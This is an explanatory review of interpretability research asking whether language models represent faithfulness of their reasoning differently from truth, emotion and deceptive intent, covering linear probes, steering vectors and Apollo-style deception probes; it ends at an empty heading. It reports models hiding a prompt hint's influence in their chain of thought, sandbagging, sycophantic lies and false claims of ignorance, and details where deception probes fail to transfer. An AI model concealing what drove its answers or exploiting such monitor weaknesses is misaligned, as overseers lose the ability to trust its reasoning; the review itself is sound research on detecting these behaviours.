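# Do language models encode properties of their own reasoning differently from facts, emotions and intentions?

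## The question and the tools used to study it

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a language model computes by examining the numbers inside it as well as the text it produces. A simple classifier can often recover from those numbers whether a statement is true, which emotion a passage involves, or whether the model intends to deceive. Attempts to recover properties of the model's own reasoning have given weaker and less consistent results, especially for whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Models may encode these properties in a different form, or the weaker results may come from problems such as bad labels or too little data.

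A model that answers C to a multiple-choice science question may switch to B, a wrong answer, when a line in the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The reasoning it writes before answering may arrive at B without mentioning the professor. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested this hint and three similar ones on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models picked the hinted wrong option 41 to 71% of the time, and in 39 to 48% of those cases their written reasoning did not mention the hint.

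A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Faithfulness* is how accurately that reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A *cue* is a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. *Cue acknowledgment* means the chain of thought mentions the cue, and *hidden cue use* means the model gives the cued answer without mentioning the cue. Nguyen and colleagues label a chain of thought faithful when it mentions the cue. They concede that this falls short of the usual meaning, since a model can mention a cue that played no part in its answer.

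These experiments need access to a model's internals, so they mostly use small models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders also cannot read the full reasoning of many large commercial systems. According to the LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models tested there show only a summary.

### What a detector would have to find

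Suppose we want to detect from the model's internals that the hint changed its answer in the professor example. We can already see that the prompt contains the hint, the model answered B, and its chain of thought omits the professor. But all of this would look the same if the model had been going to answer B anyway. We also need to show the counterfactual, that the model would have answered something else without the hint.

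Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, based their labels on that counterfactual. They ran each question with and without a hint and compared the two answers. They called a case *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *aligned* if it gave the hinted option both times, and *resistant* if it kept a different answer despite the hint. A keyword filter then removes the chains of thought that mention the hint. Among the remaining answers that match the hint, a detector that sees only the hinted run has to separate motivated from aligned cases.

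Detecting the hint is the easier part. In two of their three models, Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover which option the hint favoured from the model's internals at the end of the chain of thought with over 86% accuracy, even where the model hadn't followed the hint. But the detector has to identify a relation between the hint and an answer the model gave in a separate run, and the hinted run may not contain any trace of that answer.

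### First-order and meta-cognitive properties

A *first-order property* is a property of the world, the text or the model's current state. Examples include the fact that Paris is in France, the sadness of a passage and an intention to deceive. A *meta-cognitive property* is a property of the model's own reasoning, such as whether it is faithful, correct or confident.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) traces the distinction to Nelson and Narens, two psychologists who in 1990 separated an object level, such as searching memory for a name, from a meta level that monitors the search and decides when to stop. "Metacognition" usually covers more than reasoning. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) extends it to perception, memory and motor skills, and treats reasoning about reasoning as a restricted form. The word has no settled meaning for language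 models. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), by Liu, Gani and colleagues, finds that researchers often use it for little more than a model revising its own output.

Confidence is hard to classify because both classifications have some support. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, use a quiz question to illustrate the meta-cognitive view, in which one process generates the answer and a second-order process generates the feeling of confidence about it. But putting 90% of its probability on option B is also just a state the model is in, and reading that state requires no monitoring. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar point by comparing confidence to sentiment analysis. A model labels a review as positive by reading out its internal state, and nobody concludes that it is introspecting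 on its representation of sentiment. They reserve "second-order" for a computation that takes as its input a representation of another computation in the same system. They also suggest that the two kinds of processing fail differently, since a first-order failure makes the answer wrong, whereas a second-order failure can leave the answer right and the confidence in it badly off.

Correctness is also hard to classify, because "B is wrong" is both a fact about chemistry and a verdict on the reasoning that led to B. A detector trained on correctness labels might be picking up either. Cue acknowledgment is a property of the text once the model has written it, but before that it is a prediction about what the model will disclose. Good results on confidence or correctness therefore don't automatically carry over to faithfulness, which depends on what caused the answer.

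### Activations, probes and steering

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token it computes a vector of numbers, the *activations*. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Mirtaheri and Belkin used, each vector has 4,096 entries. Every layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running sum is called the *residual stream*, and most of the experiments discussed here measure it.

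A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activation values. In its commonest version, logistic regression, the formula is

ŷ = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation vector, w a vector of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher collects activations for examples with known labels, fits w and b on some of them and tests on the rest. The sets can be small. The LessWrong post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes probes trained on 100 examples per dataset and tested on 150 others. A property is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations, whether or not the model uses the information.

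The usual score is the *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a probe that scores every positive example above every negative one gets 1.0.

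A probe's score is informative mainly when it is measured on examples the probe wasn't trained on. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each cue to predict cue acknowledgment. Every probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data, because the activation vectors had more entries than there were training examples. Under those conditions a probe can nearly always fit the labels, even random ones. On held-out GPQA questions, the same probes scored between 0.61 and 0.70. The researchers note that even these scores are somewhat inflated, because they picked the best layer using the test set.

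Probing only observes. Steering intervenes, by adding a vector to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + α v̂

Here v̂ is a *steering vector* scaled to length one, and α sets the steering strength. A common way to compute the vector is to take the average activation over examples with a property and subtract the average over examples without it. Nguyen and colleagues did this with chains of thought that did and did not acknowledge the cue, then added the vector at one layer for every token the model generated, with α at 2.5, 5 or 7.5. If the model starts mentioning cues it would otherwise have left out, the vector has at least some causal effect on that behaviour.

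### The linear representation hypothesis

Probing and steering with single vectors both lean on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. On this picture an activation vector is roughly a sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is the fixed direction of one concept and each f is how strongly that concept is present. A linear probe can then estimate f, and steering can raise or lower it. The hypothesis comes in a modest version, on which many concepts work this way, and a sweeping one on which all of them do. The success of probes and steering vectors for many concepts supports the modest version.

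A toy model shows what linear methods can miss. Its activations have two coordinates, and it can answer only A or B. The first coordinate is +1 if the hint points to B and −1 if it points to A. The second is +1 if the model would choose B without a hint and −1 if it would choose A. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) recovers the hint perfectly, and one with weights (0, 1) recovers the choice the model would make without a hint.

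The hint contradicts the leaning at the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and agrees with it at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). These points are the corners of a square, with the two contradictions diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line separates them from the other two. If all four corners are equally common, a linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 whatever its weights, because the scores for both groups are spread symmetrically around the same midpoint. A non-linear probe that multiplies the two coordinates scores 1.0. When the model follows the hint, this contradiction is what separates motivated from aligned cases.

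Steering also fails here, because no fixed vector produces a contradiction in every case. For example, adding 2 to the first coordinate turns a hint towards A into a hint towards B. This creates a contradiction if the model itself leaned towards A, but removes one if it leaned towards B.

The same limit applies to first-order facts, so it is not specific to metacognition. If the coordinates record whether each of two characters in a story is French or German, a linear probe also cannot detect that the characters come from different countries. But if a later step required that comparison, the model could compute it and write the result along a third direction, where a linear probe would detect it.

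A failed linear probe may reflect the researcher's choice of labels more than what the model encodes. The LessWrong post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* describes an example from Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could at first recover the board from the model's activations only with non-linear probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues later got linear probes to work by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and the original probes were trained to predict the colour instead of whose piece it was.

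### Four readings of "encoded differently"

The claim that models encode meta-cognitive properties differently could mean at least four things.

On the *absent* reading, the activations don't encode the property. This is quite plausible for faithfulness, because the label depends on what the model would have done under another prompt, which the model may never compute.

On the *non-linear* reading, the activations contain the information, but no single direction encodes it. Mirtaheri and Belkin offer some support, since their non-linear probes (Recursive Feature Machines) outperformed standard linear probes on their task. The toy model is a reason for caution, because a probe that multiplies two coordinates makes the comparison itself, and its success doesn't show that the model did. The LessWrong post on linear and non-linear probes makes the related point that activations probably contain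 enough information to deduce almost anything, whether or not the model represents it.

On the *task-specific* reading, each task has its own linear direction, so a direction for "unfaithful about a professor's hint" does not help detect "unfaithful about a leaked answer key". Directions for truth can also be specific to one domain, which complicates the comparison with first-order properties. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports truth directions ranging from broadly general to narrowly domain-specific. Linear probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lying, among other cases. Faithfulness would therefore count as different in this sense only if its directions vary more between tasks than directions for truth do.

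Finally, on the *unused or unreportable* reading, the model encodes the property linearly but either doesn't act on it or can't put it into words. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a case that fits the first possibility, in which a model gets medical questions right when sampled again but wrong after extended reasoning. A linear classifier identified these failures with 71.6% balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance, but none of 29 steering configurations corrected them. To test what models can report, Ji-An and colleagues gave them labels derived from their own activations and asked them to predict such labels for new sentences. The models did much worse than an ideal observer of the same activations, which the researchers take to mean that models can report only a subset of what they encode. Singh and colleagues dispute that these predictions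 involve access to internal states. Other experiments address the same question by injecting a concept into the activations and asking the model whether it notices.

Each reading leads to different expectations for experiments:

| Reading | What probes should show | What steering should show |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Linear and non-linear probes both near 0.5 once the prompt's contents no longer give the label away | A vector built from the labels does no better than a random one of equal length |
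| Non-linear | Linear probes near 0.5, non-linear probes well above it on the same data | A fixed vector shifts some cases the right way and others the wrong way, with little net change |
| Task-specific | High AUROC on the training task and a sharp drop on others; directions from different tasks nearly at right angles | Vectors work on the task that produced them and fail elsewhere |
| Unused or unreportable | High linear AUROC that carries over between tasks | Pushing along the probe's direction leaves behaviour unchanged, or the model cannot report a property that a probe reads easily |

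The steering column is less trustworthy than the probing column. A vector built from texts that do or don't mention a cue may encode a habit of talking about hints, and could raise cue acknowledgment even in a model with no internal record of why it answered as it did. Nguyen and colleagues also found no relationship, across the four GPQA cues, between how well a probe could decode acknowledgment and how much steering changed it. This mismatch is less surprising because their steering vectors were not the probes' own weight vectors, but it does mean that neither measurement can replace the other.

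More than one of the four readings can be true at once. For example, a property might have a different direction in every task, and the model might not use it in any of them. All four readings claim a difference between properties of the model's own reasoning and first-order properties, such as facts, emotions and intentions. A faithfulness probe with an AUROC of 0.65 is therefore evidence for the hypothesis only if a probe for a first-order property of similar logical complexity does better on the same model, with as many examples and labels of similar quality.

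### Where the hypothesis comes from

The hypothesis is a conjecture about language models with no attributed author. The closest ideas come from psychology and neuroscience. In Nelson and Narens's scheme, the meta level maintains a model of the object level but not the reverse, and this asymmetry makes it natural to expect two kinds of representation. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) explicitly distinguishes two kinds in brains. First-order representations are about the environment, and higher-order representations are about first-order ones, encoding for instance how noisy they are. The paper also discusses a theory of consciousness that is very close to the conjecture, in which the content of a first-order representation reappears at the higher level, perhaps "redescribed in a different format".

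It is doubtful how much of this transfers to language models. Ji-An and colleagues note that the two levels rely on distinct neural mechanisms in the human brain, but distinct mechanisms could still encode information in the same format. In another theory that Peters and Azimi Asrari review, the higher-order representation has a single dimension, the strength of the first-order signal. If a language model worked this way, a linear probe would be well suited to detecting that representation. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* also provides direct evidence against the strongest version of the conjecture. It reports that faithfulness is "to some extent" encoded as linear directions in a model's middle and late layers.

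### Rival explanations

Four other explanations could produce weak faithfulness probes even if models encoded every property in the same way.

- **Unreliable labels.** Random errors in the labels, or *label noise*, drag down any probe's score, and faithfulness labels are shaky enough that chains of thought that fail a hint test often pass another test, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found.
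- **Relational labels.** Faithfulness may be hard for linear probes because it compares two variables, as in the toy model, and first-order comparisons would then be equally hard.
- **Small samples.** A few hundred examples may be too few to find a faint direction among thousands of dimensions.
- **Probes that read the prompt.** A probe may pick up the wording or topic of the question, which can inflate its score on familiar prompts and sink it on new ones; Singh and colleagues check for this by training probes on the input embeddings alone, before any layer has processed them, and in their re-examination of Ji-An and colleagues' experiment such probes often matched the model's own predictions.

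## How facts, emotions and deceptive intent appear in activations

Probes for truth and for deception score close to 1.0 when the training and test examples come from the same dataset. Many of them do much worse on examples from another dataset, and some rank those examples backwards. These results only partly support the hypothesis's assumption that first-order properties have clean linear directions, so a fair comparison with faithfulness has to include tests on unfamiliar data.

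### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether one direction in a model's activations separates true from false statements across topics and sentence forms. They used fixed templates to write datasets of simple sentences that placed cities in countries, compared two numbers or translated Spanish words. In further datasets, they negated these sentences with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or". They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

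True sentences are often more predictable than false ones, so a probe that seems to detect truth may only be detecting how likely the text is. Negated sentences help separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranks "France" as the most likely next word, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for plain city sentences and −0.63 for negated ones. They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where likely text tends to be false, so the models encode more than plausibility.

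To find where in a sentence the model stores its truth, they ran a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one layer and token at a time. Swaps over the end of the sentence, including the full stop, moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE", so they took their activations from there. Their simplest probe uses the same difference of averages as a steering vector,

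θ = μ₊ − μ₋

with μ₊ for true statements and μ₋ for false ones. Logistic regression can tilt away from this direction to avoid interference from some other feature that overlaps with truth.

The probes transferred well in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark then intervened on the model. They gave it two translation statements with verdicts and a third without one, and added θ to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false. Let D be the model's average probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE". They measured the effect as

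(D\* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

where D₊ is the value for true statements, D₋ for false ones, and D\* for false ones after the intervention. A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction from the city sentences and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33, although the two probes classified the translation statements about equally well.

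In this experiment, the difference-in-means direction from the likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though that text contained no facts. Marks and Tegmark list this among the results they couldn't explain. A vector can evidently change which statements a model labels true without being a good detector of truth, so we should be careful about steering in general.

### What later work changed about truth directions

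The original result has held up against the simplest objection, that the probes were detecting wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier with access only to short word sequences scores close to chance on most of the truth datasets. In one exception, the classifier was trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences, and its accuracy was 0.00. A score this far below chance means that the classifier had learned a real pattern, but the pattern's relation to the label reversed in the test set, because the numbers that make one kind of sentence true make the other kind false.

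Activation probes can invert in the same way. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, but the inversion disappeared in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change with model size. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in the 13B model and along a shared direction in the 70B model. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because it was trained on too early a layer, or too small a model, to find the more abstract property.

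Truth probes have more trouble generalizing across different kinds of truth than across negation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained one probe per question-answering dataset. Probes for general factual recall worked on each other's datasets, but probes generally failed on new tasks, and most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so calling these directions "near-orthogonal" overstates the result.

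The angle may also be the wrong thing to measure. Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero between most of their truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B, even between definitional and empirical truths, where the probe transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. Activations in that model have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can differ wildly in the other dimensions without this affecting how they rank examples. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

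cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. Without the same correction, two faithfulness vectors at nearly right angles are therefore weak evidence that a model has a separate direction for each task.

Transfer did break down for sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular option. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model switched from its first answer to the user's, and used cases where the user preferred the model's first answer as honest controls. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on this dataset. A probe trained on the sycophancy data scored above 0.95 on held-out examples, and one trained on all the datasets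 together did well on each.

This matters a great deal for the hypothesis because the dataset has almost the same structure as Mirtaheri and Belkin's motivated and aligned cases. The label compares the user's preference with an answer from a separate run, and a linear probe decodes it easily. However, in one version of the dataset, Ying and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had first answered correctly. Every lie in that version is also a wrong answer, so the probe may be detecting wrong answers instead of the switch. The answers are also short, with no chain of thought between the user's suggestion and the model's reply.

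*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to study why language models would encode truth linearly. In the toy model's training data, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorises individual facts, and much later learns to separate true from false linearly because this helps it predict the text that follows. If real models learn truth this way, there is less reason to expect a direction for faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches the model's own computations. Text written by people contains no record of those computations, so tracking faithfulness would help the model little during pretraining. Later training on the model's own reasoning might change that.

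### Emotion vectors

Researchers usually compute emotion vectors from averages, much as Marks and Tegmark computed θ. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), the vector for each emotion is its average activation over many scenarios, minus the average over all emotions, scaled to length one. To test these vectors, the paper removed the instruction naming the emotion from the system prompt and instead added the vector at the last token of the user's message. On held-out scenarios, this produced the intended emotion 91.22% of the time. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead steers Llama-3-70B with the weights of a probe that separates two emotions.

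The most detailed study is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examined the company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, where the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

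These emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the prompts differ only in the number of milligrams. The emotion readings shifted as the dose rose from safe to dangerous levels. The vectors for joy and sadness also point in partly opposite directions, as their meanings would suggest.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the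 size of this steering effect closely followed the vector's original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85). Nguyen and colleagues did not find this link between prediction and steering for cue acknowledgment.

But the emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current phrase, and Sofroniew and colleagues could not find a direction for a speaker's lasting mood. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character's emotion was expressed, hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it overfitted. If the model does represent a lasting mood, they think it does so non-linearly, or leaves the information in earlier tokens for attention to retrieve.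 A character's mood is a first-order property by any definition, yet this is the kind of result that the hypothesis predicts for metacognition.

Emotion vectors look less distinct in small models than in Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models from 124 million to 3 billion parameters and finds none in which "happy" and "sad" point in opposite directions. The average cosine between emotions stayed above 0.35. Some of the contrast with Claude may come from the method, since subtracting the average emotion vector removes what all the vectors share and lowers the cosines. Steering still changed the models' behaviour at every size.

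### Apollo's deception probes and the tests on smaller models

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained a probe for deceptive intent on Llama-3.3-70B without using realistic lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each training example combines a simple factual statement with a system prompt that tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply, so the same words appear under both prompts. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true. A logistic regression is trained to predict which prompt the model received from its activations on the remaining tokens.

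Apollo tested the probe on role-played lies, concealed insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. These scores measure transfer, since the training data contained only simple facts.

A 2026 test applied similar probes to five open Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of Apollo's three deception datasets and tested on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 transfers to another dataset. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, which means they usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones.

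This test differed too much from Apollo's to count as a failed replication. The models were much smaller, and the probes learned from individual deception datasets instead of paired facts. The small models also processed lies written by the 70B model instead of writing their own, so the probes could at best detect that a model recognises deceptive text, not that it intends to deceive. The test does show that a score around 0.9 on one dataset is very little evidence that a probe has found a general direction for deception.

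Natarajan and colleagues changed fewer things at once. They kept Apollo's method but used Gemma-2-9B, which wrote its own replies. The probe's mean AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689, ranging from 0.984 on a set of explicit lies to 0.374 on one where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows. Probes trained separately on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a linear signal was available in nearly every dataset.

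*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) returned to Llama-3.3-70B, using a benchmark of lies the model itself had produced. The benchmark's standard probe, trained on paired honest and deceptive instructions much like Apollo's, scored 0.12 on the hardest dataset, so model size can't fully explain the poor transfer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also found no steady improvement with size in the Gemma 3 family. A probe trained on instructed lies and tested on lies that contradict the model's own beliefs scored 0.217 at 1 billion parameters, 0.753 at 12 billion and 0.147 at 27 billion.

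### What the deception probes detect

Deception probes lose little accuracy when the topic changes. *Rift* (2026) reports that they transfer perfectly between subjects such as geography and science in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. However, all the examples used the same prompt template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template.

Kumar has more direct evidence that probes can respond to the prompt. Between 29 and 41% of his "deceptive" examples contained no lie, because the model answered correctly despite being told to answer falsely. The 4B model's probe scored 0.998 on the deceptive examples that contained lies and 0.999 on those that didn't. It was detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention that followed from it, rather than the lie itself.

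Kumar's ordinary linear probes each use a single direction, and they scored at least 0.998. He still concludes that deception doesn't lie along a single direction, because one dimension gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80 on the same data. But that dimension was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, which need not be the one that tracks deception. His experiment with writing styles is more informative. Standard probes for the 27B model fell to chance when the model wrote in certain styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's. Training on four of the eight styles brought the mean score on the other four back to 0.983. As with Ying and colleagues' joint truth probe, a general direction existed, but the original probes missed it because their training data was too narrow.

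The hardest lies in Al Zami and colleagues' benchmark are false claims of ignorance, in which the model responds that it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question it demonstrably can answer. An honest denial may use the same sentence, so the two may differ only in whether the model can answer. The standard probe scored 0.12 on this dataset using layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's strict threshold.

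Al Zami and colleagues built a different direction for these cases. They put the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then took the difference between the average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. In the earlier toy model, a lie of this kind is a mismatch between two variables, the model's reply and its knowledge. When the reply is always the same, only knowledge varies, so a straight line can separate the cases. Researchers could do something similar with faithfulness by holding the hint and the final answer fixed.

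### When steering vectors are unreliable

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that for several concepts the vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. How steerable a behaviour was depended mostly on the dataset and less on the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but often moved it the opposite way on individual inputs.

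Braun and colleagues traced much of this to the training examples. When the examples come in pairs, the steering vector is the average of the differences within each pair, and steering worked better when those differences pointed in similar directions.

The reason is geometric. If every difference is scaled to length one and the average cosine between two of them is c, then with many pairs, the average cosine between a single difference and the steering vector is about √c. When c is 0.64, a typical difference has a cosine of about 0.8 with the steering vector, so pushing along the vector does roughly what that example requires. When c is 0.04, the cosine is about 0.2, and most of the push is in directions unrelated to the example.

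In the toy model, the difference between a contradicting hint and an agreeing one is (−2, 0) when the model leans towards B and (2, 0) when it leans towards A. These differences average to zero, so there is no steering vector.

Steering also gives mixed results for truth, so a weak steering effect doesn't show that a property is metacognitive. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised it by 0.05 on average. The general truth direction lowered it by 0.07, even though it was the better detector across domains. If a faithfulness vector steers poorly, we should first check how well the differences it was trained on agree with each other.

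### How large the gap is under the same tests

The probe scores for truth and deception can be compared with each other but not with the emotion results, because the emotion studies mostly measured steering.

| Property and models | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of truth, Llama-3.3-70B (Ying and colleagues) | Above 0.95 | Up to 0.99 between kinds of truth; about 0.55 on sycophantic lies |
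| Deception, Gemma-2-9B (Natarajan and colleagues) | At least 0.993 on nine of ten | 0.689 on average, trained on paired facts |
| Deception, Gemma 3, 1B to 27B (Kumar) | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.52 on average over 24 transfers |
| Deception, five models of 1B to 9B | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.468 on average |

Nguyen and colleagues' probes for cue acknowledgment scored 0.61 to 0.70 on held-out questions from their own task. First-order probes score roughly 0.2 to 0.4 higher on the same kind of test. Probes for plain factual truth keep most of that advantage when tested on other datasets, but deception probes other than Apollo's average between 0.47 and 0.69, no better than the acknowledgment probes do on their own task. Many deception probes drop to chance on a new task, so the same failure in a faithfulness probe wouldn't be evidence for a special format.

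The gap on the same dataset still needs explaining, but some of it probably comes from easier labels. A deception probe can score well by detecting an instruction to lie. A probe on the cue-acknowledgment data can't use that shortcut, because every prompt contains a cue. The closest first-order match is the sycophancy dataset, where the paired prompts differ only in which answer the user prefers, and a linear probe still scored above 0.95 on it. That leaves the hypothesis to explain a gap of at least 0.25 between a 70B model giving short answers and models of 4 to 12 billion parameters writing out their reasoning.

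## A linear direction for faithful self-explanations

Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would mention a hint, and the probes did only moderately well. *NeuroFaith* instead judges explanations against the model's activations, and reports that faithfulness has a linear structure. It finds that linear probes can detect unfaithful explanations, and that adding a vector to the activations makes some of them faithful. This would count against the hypothesis, because researchers find truth and deceptive intent in activations with the same methods. But the faithfulness labels were themselves computed from activations, and that alone may make them easy to recover from activations.

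### Explaining an answer after giving it

In these experiments, the model first answers a question, and the user then asks for a simple explanation of the answer. The explanation can't have influenced the answer, so it is faithful only if it accurately describes the computation that already produced the answer. A chain of thought can help produce the answer, so it may behave differently, and the researchers leave it to future work.

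They look inside the model because most other tests compare one piece of its behaviour with another. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* argues that such tests measure self-consistency. A model could pass them by giving explanations that fit its answers, even if it computed the answers another way.

### One question from answer to score

Most of the results concern two-hop questions, which require an intermediate fact called the bridge. For example, to find the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, one must first know that her husband is Noam Chomsky. The experiments used 3,000 such questions per model, half answered correctly and half incorrectly. The models were three Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

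In the Chomsky example, the model correctly answers "William Chomsky", but its explanation gives Carol's husband as Morris Halle and William as Halle's father. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts "Morris Halle" from the explanation as the bridge.

The next step uses Patchscopes, a method for describing activations in words. It inserts an activation vector from the original question into a separate prompt, "What is the following?", and the model describes the vector as if it were a word. The researchers take the vectors for the last token of "Carol Chomsky" at seven layers and insert each one at two layers of the second prompt, which gives 14 descriptions. Several describe Noam Chomsky and none mentions Halle, so the explanation scores 0. It would have scored 1 if any description had mentioned Halle, even though he is the wrong man, because it would have matched the model's own mistake.

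A match shows that the bridge is decodable, but not that the model used it to reach the answer. In this example, the decoded token is the surname "Chomsky", and the description might have come from the name alone, because Noam is by far the best-known person who has it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a more general version of this problem. On some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could get from the input text.

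A missing match is also ambiguous. Even when the Gemma models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the right bridge in only 48 to 65% of cases. The model may have memorised the answer without going through the bridge, or Patchscopes may have missed it. The score counts both cases as unfaithfulness if the explanation names the right bridge.

### Scoring explanations of classifications

The researchers used a different method for two classification tasks, which were sorting news articles by subject (AGNews) and legal clauses by type (Ledgar). They compute a difference-in-means vector c for each concept, such as "sports events", and then remove the concept gradually,

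h′ = h − λc

with λ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and fit a straight line to the probability of the model's original prediction. The slope measures the concept's importance, and the researchers set it to zero if it isn't statistically significant. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation that turn out to be important. One explanation of a legal clause named three concepts, of which two were important, so it scored 0.67.

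This score tests whether the concepts influence the prediction. The published formula counts positive slopes, but removing a concept that supports a prediction should lower the prediction's probability and give a negative slope. This is presumably a notation error. The researchers also kept only explanations whose concepts a linear probe could detect, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that the model encodes non-linearly.

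### How well the probes work

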